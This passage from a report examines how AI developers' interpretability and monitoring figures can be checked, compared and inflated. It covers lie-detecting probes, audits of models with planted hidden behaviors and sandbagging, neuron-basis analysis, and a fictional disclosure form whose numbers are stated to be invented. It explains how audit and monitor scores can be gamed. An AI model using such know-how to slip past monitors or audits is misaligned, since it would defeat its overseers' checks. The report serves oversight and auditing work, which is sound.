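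Working for the companies may also make it harder for these reviewers to work for the regulator. When the European Commission appoints an independent expert, its July regulation requires it to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify the expert, but few organisations have the skills to inspect a large model's activations, and several of them now have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic.

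### What each number takes to check

Some figures require almost complete access to the model, while others require only records or the right to submit test cases:

| Figure | What a reviewer needs | What an outsider can do with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of a dictionary | The dictionary and the model's activations | Repeat the method, but not check the figure |
| Share of features or transcripts examined | Internal records, including failed attempts | Nothing |
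| False positive rate of a probe on customers' conversations | A random sample of conversations with the probe's scores | Measure the rate on public conversations |
| Miss rate for planted behaviors | Permission to train versions of the model | Run the whole test |
| Effect of steering or ablation | The ability to change activations | Run the whole test |

A reviewer can measure a probe's error rates without seeing the model's weights. The developer first states the probe's threshold. The reviewer then sends an unlabeled mix of harmless transcripts and transcripts with known lies, and the developer returns the probe's scores. The reviewer has to trust the developer to run the probe it uses in practice. The lies should come from the developer's model, since the probe may react differently to text that another model wrote.

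Outsiders can use open models to test a developer's method, but not to check the results it reports for its own model. If the developer publishes how it built a probe or trained its auditors, anyone can follow the same steps on a Llama or Qwen model with planted behaviors and count how many of those behaviors go undetected. A low miss rate wouldn't prove that the method works on Claude or GPT-6, but a high one would be a good reason to ask the developer for evidence that it does.

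## Comparing the figures between developers, and how they can be gamed

Suppose developer A reports that its dictionary explains 99.9% of the variance in its model's activations, and developer B reports 92%. In A's model, one direction holds 99% of the variance. In B's model, the top direction holds 20%. If both dictionaries copy that direction perfectly, all of the error falls on the rest, the content variance:

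| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99.9% | 92% |
| Variance unexplained | 0.1% | 8% |
| Share of variance outside the top direction | 1% | 80% |
| Content variance unexplained | 0.1/1 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |

A's reported error is 80 times smaller, but by the more useful measure the two dictionaries are equally good.

Rounding makes A's figure less precise than it looks. "99.9%" could stand for anything from 99.85% to 99.95%, so A's content error could be between 5% and 15%. B's "92%" is rounded to a whole number, but its content error must be between 9.4% and 10.6%. A would have to report its figure to two decimal places to be as precise about its content error.

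### What has to match

Content variance is easier to compare than total variance, but developers still have to agree on which tokens to count. Even the same rule can affect two models differently. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text, the top direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The other settings that affect each figure also have to match. Depending on the figure, these include the layer, text, dictionary size, sparsity, and ablation method or baseline. For monitors, they include the threshold rule, the labels and the mix of cases. For audits, they include the planted behaviors, how the developer trained them in, and what access the auditors had.

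Dictionary size matters because a dictionary with unlimited entries could have one for every possible activation. *SAEBench* points out that such a dictionary could reconstruct all activations perfectly, using one entry at a time, without explaining any of them. It recommends comparing dictionaries across a range of sparsities, from 20 to 200 active features per token.

Raw increases in loss are also hard to compare. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. If loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, the first model then predicts only as well as one trained with 0.3% of its compute, and the second as well as one trained with 12%. Converting to compute therefore makes the figures more comparable, but Neel Nanda replied in the same thread that finding the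 right curve relating a model's loss to compute is quite hard. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If A's tokens average four characters and B's average five, an increase of 0.10 per token is 0.025 per character for A and 0.020 for B.

The difficulty of planted behaviors is probably the hardest thing to match. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method planted it. An investigator model using activation oracles identified the quirks 41.1% of the time on average.

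The researchers also made "students" by training a clean model of the other type on conversations written by a model with the quirk. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified only 16.3% of the students' quirks. So if developer A tested its auditors on the first kind of model and developer B tested its auditors on students, A would report a 59% miss rate and B would report 84%, even though they used the same tool and the behaviors were about equally strong.

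There is no standard correction for this. The training method that produced the most detectable quirks varied by quirk, tool and base model. Mixing in unrelated training data made some quirks harder to detect and others easier. Tools generally did better when they could compare the model with its original version, which an auditor of a real model may not have. The test models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects in a commercial model is uncertain.

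Some differences between developers will also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran the tests in *SAEBench* five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. The scores from two single runs must be at least 0.008 apart to differ reliably on the best probing test, but at least 0.086 apart on one version of the test for removing spurious correlations. In a comparison of four similar dictionaries, each trained three times, a different dictionary scored highest for each training seed on several tests.

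Some figures keep their meaning better than others when the model changes:

| Figure | Can readers compare it between models? |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | No, because models distribute their variance differently |
| Content variance explained | Roughly, with the same token rule, sparsity and kind of layer |
| Number of features found | No, because it depends on the dictionary's size and the counting rule |
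| Rise in loss, converted to training compute | Yes, if both developers have reliable curves |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | Only for the same task, prompts and ablation |
| Miss rate for planted behaviors | Only with the same behaviors, training methods and strength |
| Recall and false positive rate of a monitor | Yes, on the same kinds of transcripts with the same labelling rules |

The monitor's error rates are the most reliable of these figures because they measure how often the monitor is wrong about what a model did, which people can define without referring to the model's activations.

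### Neurons leave no reconstruction error to compare

The figures are hardest to compare when one developer doesn't use a copy, for example because it studies the model's neurons directly. A neuron is a unit in one of the model's MLP layers. For each token it computes a single number, and the model multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. These contributions add up to exactly the layer's output, so a developer who studies neurons could truthfully report a reconstruction error of zero without understanding any of them.

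Researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the most famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, and that much of the apparent mess came from weak tools and design flaws in early models. On this account, most of the rest comes from neurons gradually coming to respond to related cases. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

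In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, tools and measures all differ, so the two results don't show how much any one of them contributed to the difference.

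The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. The essay includes a rough number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and it warns against treating that number as precise.

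In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Anthropic's fellows counted the concepts that neurons add to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the Gospel of John. Its inputs are unrelated, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely in the output, because the program is called John the Ripper. By this method, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's estimate, because the two count different things.

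The fellows also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An auditor who switches off one neuron for a dangerous fact has therefore probably not removed the fact.

Goodfire's follow-up paper offers figures that could take the place of reconstruction error. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model in which only some of the neurons take part in processing each token. They report three main results:

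1. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
2. From a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
3. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired.

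These are good things to measure, but each needs to be put in more concrete terms. On the same illustrative curve as before, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing 44% of the training compute. In a model that uses 100,000 neurons per token, the 7.8% of activations that remain would still be 7,800 numbers to read for every token.

The second test is fairly easy because it uses random text, almost none of which resembles what the neuron responds to. Passages on closely related topics would make it harder. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, fewer than 2% of the judge's positive predictions will be right. Most of a probe's alarms are false for the same reason when bad transcripts are rare.

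The third figure depends on its ceiling, which is the most loss a simulation could recover. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.06, then a simulation that reaches 73% of the ceiling recovers 0.044, or 44% of the increase. The figure also covers only one neuron at a time, and errors could add up if someone simulated thousands at once.

Tigges and colleagues find that the strongest activations matter most to the model's behavior and are also the easiest to describe. This makes neurons much more practical to study, but it is less reassuring for a safety claim because an auditor may be looking for the exceptions. The paper includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. If a neuron's rare second role were concealing mistakes from the user, a description of its main role would omit it.

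Neurons and dictionaries can be compared directly on sparsity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionary features. Methods can also be compared by their performance on a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

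A developer who bases a safety claim on neurons should therefore report:

- how much the loss rises when the model keeps only the activations that the descriptions cover, and how many of these there are per token
- how often the descriptions miss a neuron's activations, and how often they wrongly predict one, including on closely related text
- how many neurons in a random sample have no adequate description, and what counts as adequate
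- what the analysis leaves out, such as attention heads
- how a dictionary, a probe and a monitor that reads text do on the same task

Developers can also measure the first item for a dictionary by inserting the dictionary's reconstruction into the model. If both developers convert the result to training compute, it is the closest thing they have to a common unit.

### How honest-looking choices raise the figures

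Earlier research on explanation methods showed that people can deliberately manipulate a model or its explanations so that the explanations look harmless. Developers can get better figures without such manipulation. Every figure discussed so far depends on defensible choices, some of which raise the figure without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

In the table, "observed" means that somebody measured the effect of the choice, not that a developer made the choice in order to mislead.

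| Figure | Choice that raises it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Testing on short passages, which contain more first tokens | Observed: 97.6% instead of 88.1% for one dictionary |
| Loss recovered | Comparing with a model whose activations are all zero | Observed: 98.2% for a GPT-4 dictionary that cost about 90% of the training compute |
| Recall of known features | Allowing more active features per token | Observed on artificial data |
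| Average interpretability score | Including many features that are easy to explain | Observed: partly random dictionaries do nearly as well |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | Choosing the ablation after seeing the results | Effect of the ablation observed; choosing it afterwards is only possible |
| Share of prompts explained | Trying prompts that suit the method | Possible |
| Success in audits | Planting behaviors by an easy method | Effect of the method observed |
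| Success in audits | Using auditors who know the list of behaviors | Possible |
| Recall of a probe | Setting the threshold too low | Observed as an apparent mistake: 96% instead of 73% |
| Share of neurons with one job | Ignoring weak activations | Direction observed, size unclear |

Text can also be easy because the same concepts keep occurring together. *SynthSAEBench* found that when its artificial features were more strongly correlated, dictionaries explained more variance but became slightly worse at identifying the features. A developer who evaluates a dictionary on repetitive customer-service chats might get the same result, and could defend the choice of data as representative of what customers write.

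*SynthSAEBench* also shows that dictionaries with more features active per token caught more occurrences of the true features (higher recall) but raised more false alarms. Reporting only recall would make the densest dictionary look best.

Random baselines show roughly how much of an interpretability score a dictionary can get without full training. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behavior, the partly random ones scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. If a developer reports a score of 0.90 without the baseline, readers can't tell how little of it is due to full training.

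The method of ablation can change a result greatly. Delisle and Tan ranked features in GPT-2 by how much damage resulted from replacing their values with others drawn at random. When they replaced a feature's value at every token, 4% of the top 50 features recurred in a second training run. With the same dictionaries, 83% recurred when they replaced the value only at tokens where the feature was active. Both are reasonable ways to measure importance.

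Developers who choose dictionaries by the usual score, variance explained, can sometimes reject the better one. For Qwen, the same researchers rescaled the activations before training so that no direction dominates. This cut the content error by 39% compared with a standard dictionary but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value, so the rescaled dictionary would lose on variance explained.

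Audits can be gamed when the list of planted behaviors is public, because an auditor can guess from the list. *AuditBench* gives the auditor ten guesses, and there are only 14 behaviors. An auditor who knows the list and always submits the same ten would be right about 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without examining any of them. The best tool in the original study reached 58%. Scores could also be inflated without deliberate cheating, since the descriptions of the behaviors are online and future AI auditors may well have been trained on them.

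Reporting the best of several attempts inflates any figure that contains noise. Suppose a developer trains 20 probes, each of which really detects 80% of lies, and tests them on 50 known lies. The best probe will typically score about 90% by chance. The developer can avoid this by choosing the probe on one set of lies and reporting its result on another, or can at least disclose that it tested 20 probes.

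### What the remedies cost

Fixed definitions are the simplest remedy. If all developers divide total error by total variance, include the first token and report the top direction's share, a reader can do the calculation for A and B above. But a standard can preserve a mistake. *SAEBench* became the usual set of tests for dictionaries in 2025. A year later, David Chanin, one of its co-authors, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two of its scores, when measured by removing 500 features at a time, fell as dictionaries were trained for longer. If a regulator had required high values of these scores, developers could have complied by training their dictionaries less.

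Reporting several numbers together makes results harder to inflate, provided that improving one tends to worsen another. Raising more alarms increases recall but also the false positive rate, and using more active features increases the variance explained but makes the result harder to read. However, a developer with dozens of scores to choose from can nearly always find a few on which its method wins. When Chanin compared very different dictionaries, the tests broadly agreed on the ranking (an average correlation of 0.44), but they hardly agreed when the dictionaries were similar (0.08). Developers should therefore have to commit to a list of scores in advance and publish all of them.

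Developers can show their methods on the same open models, and much of the shared material they need already exists. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries for open models from several companies, and its *The Residual Stream* announced in November 2026 that the site had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users. Szablewski and colleagues released their test models and the training data. The computing needed is modest. *SAEBench* was designed so that its tests would take one or two hours per dictionary, and training a dictionary on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* takes 15–20 minutes on one GPU.

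Public models become less useful for testing interpretability methods as people tune the methods to those models. A good result on a public model also may not carry over to the model the developer sells.

A test held by a third party deals with both problems. The third party would plant behaviors in versions of the developer's own model, add some versions with no planted behavior, and give them all to the developer's auditors without saying which is which. This is the best remedy available for miss rates, and also the most expensive:

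- Human auditors are slow. The sandbagging audit described earlier took 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 hours each. At that rate, 59 models, the number needed to show a miss rate below 5% with a perfect score, would take nearly 1,900 hours, about a year's work for one person. AI agents would be cheaper, but the result would then apply to the agents.
- The third party needs to train the model. If the developer runs the training itself, its staff can read the data and learn the answers, so either the auditors have to be kept apart from those staff or outsiders need access inside the company.
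- Each team can face a given behavior only once, as in Anthropic's auditing game.
- The third party needs several training methods, since one method can make all the behaviors too easy.

The last of these may be affordable. Planting a quirk during a model's original training is realistic but expensive. Szablewski and colleagues also tested student models, which were trained to imitate models that had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The students were at least as hard to audit and cost far less. The investigator identified the quirk in 6.0% of them, compared with 10.8% of the models that acquired it in a rerun of one stage of the original training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using both kinds of model and reporting how strongly each test model shows its behavior.

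Regulators with small staffs could check a single required metric, the public could understand it, and developers couldn't swap it for a more flattering one. But no candidate suits all the claims that developers make. For example, reconstruction error doesn't apply to neurons or probes, and a probe's recall can't be used to evaluate a circuit. A required metric would also push developers towards whichever method scores well on it, and they would have little reason to abandon that method if a better one came along. All developers would be optimising for the same metric, and researchers are still discovering flaws in metrics that the field has used for years.

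Requiring developers to fill in a form seems better than requiring them to report a particular metric. The form could list the items that a reporting standard for interpretability would need, and a developer would have to write "not measured" where it has no figure. A form takes more effort to read, and two forms won't always be comparable, but readers can at least see why they aren't.

### A model disclosure

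The table below is a completed example for a fictional Model X. **All of its numbers are invented.** The limit in the first row is calculated from the rows below it. The monitor detects 82% of known lies, so checking 40,000 transcripts is roughly equivalent to checking 32,800 without missing any lies. Reviewers found three lies, which puts the 95% upper limit on the expected number at about 7.8. Dividing 7.8 by 32,800 gives 2.4 per 10,000.

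| Item | Invented entry for Model X |
|---|---|
| Claim | In coding work, the model lies to users in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 transcripts, if its real lies are as easy to detect as planted ones |
| What the monitor reads | Activations of the release version at layer 40 of 80, for every token the model writes |
| Coverage | 40,000 transcripts, drawn at random from 2,000,000 (2%) |
| Threshold | Set on 20,000 other harmless transcripts, so that 1% of them raise an alarm |
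| Alarms | 420, all read by two reviewers: 3 lies and 417 false alarms |
| Known lies missed | 36 of 200, from 20 versions of Model X trained to lie; between 0 and 7 of 10 for each version |
| Simpler method | A monitor that reads text, with the same false positive rate, missed 30 of the 200; the two together missed 14 |
| Meaningless control | A random direction, with its threshold set by the same rule, missed 198 of the 200 |
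| Failed attempts | Four other probes, rejected on separate data before this test |
| Dictionary used to look for other signs of deception | 1,048,576 features, 80 active per token |
| Reconstruction on coding transcripts, first tokens included | 97% of all variance; the top direction holds 80%; 85% of content variance |
| Effect of inserting the copy | Loss rises from 1.80 to 1.89, equivalent to keeping about 38% of the training compute |
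| Features examined | 600 (0.06% of the dictionary), of which 410 recur in a second training run |
| Blind audit run by an outside group | Auditors missed 12 of 30 planted behaviors (95% upper limit 57%); without interpretability tools they missed 17 |
| Difficulty of the audit | Three training methods; each behavior appears in 60–70% of relevant test prompts |
| Models without a planted behavior | Auditors wrongly accused 1 of 10 (95% upper limit 39%) |
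| Same audit method on an open model | Missed 14 of 30; code, test models and transcripts are public |
| Not measured | Lies by omission; conversations in languages other than English |
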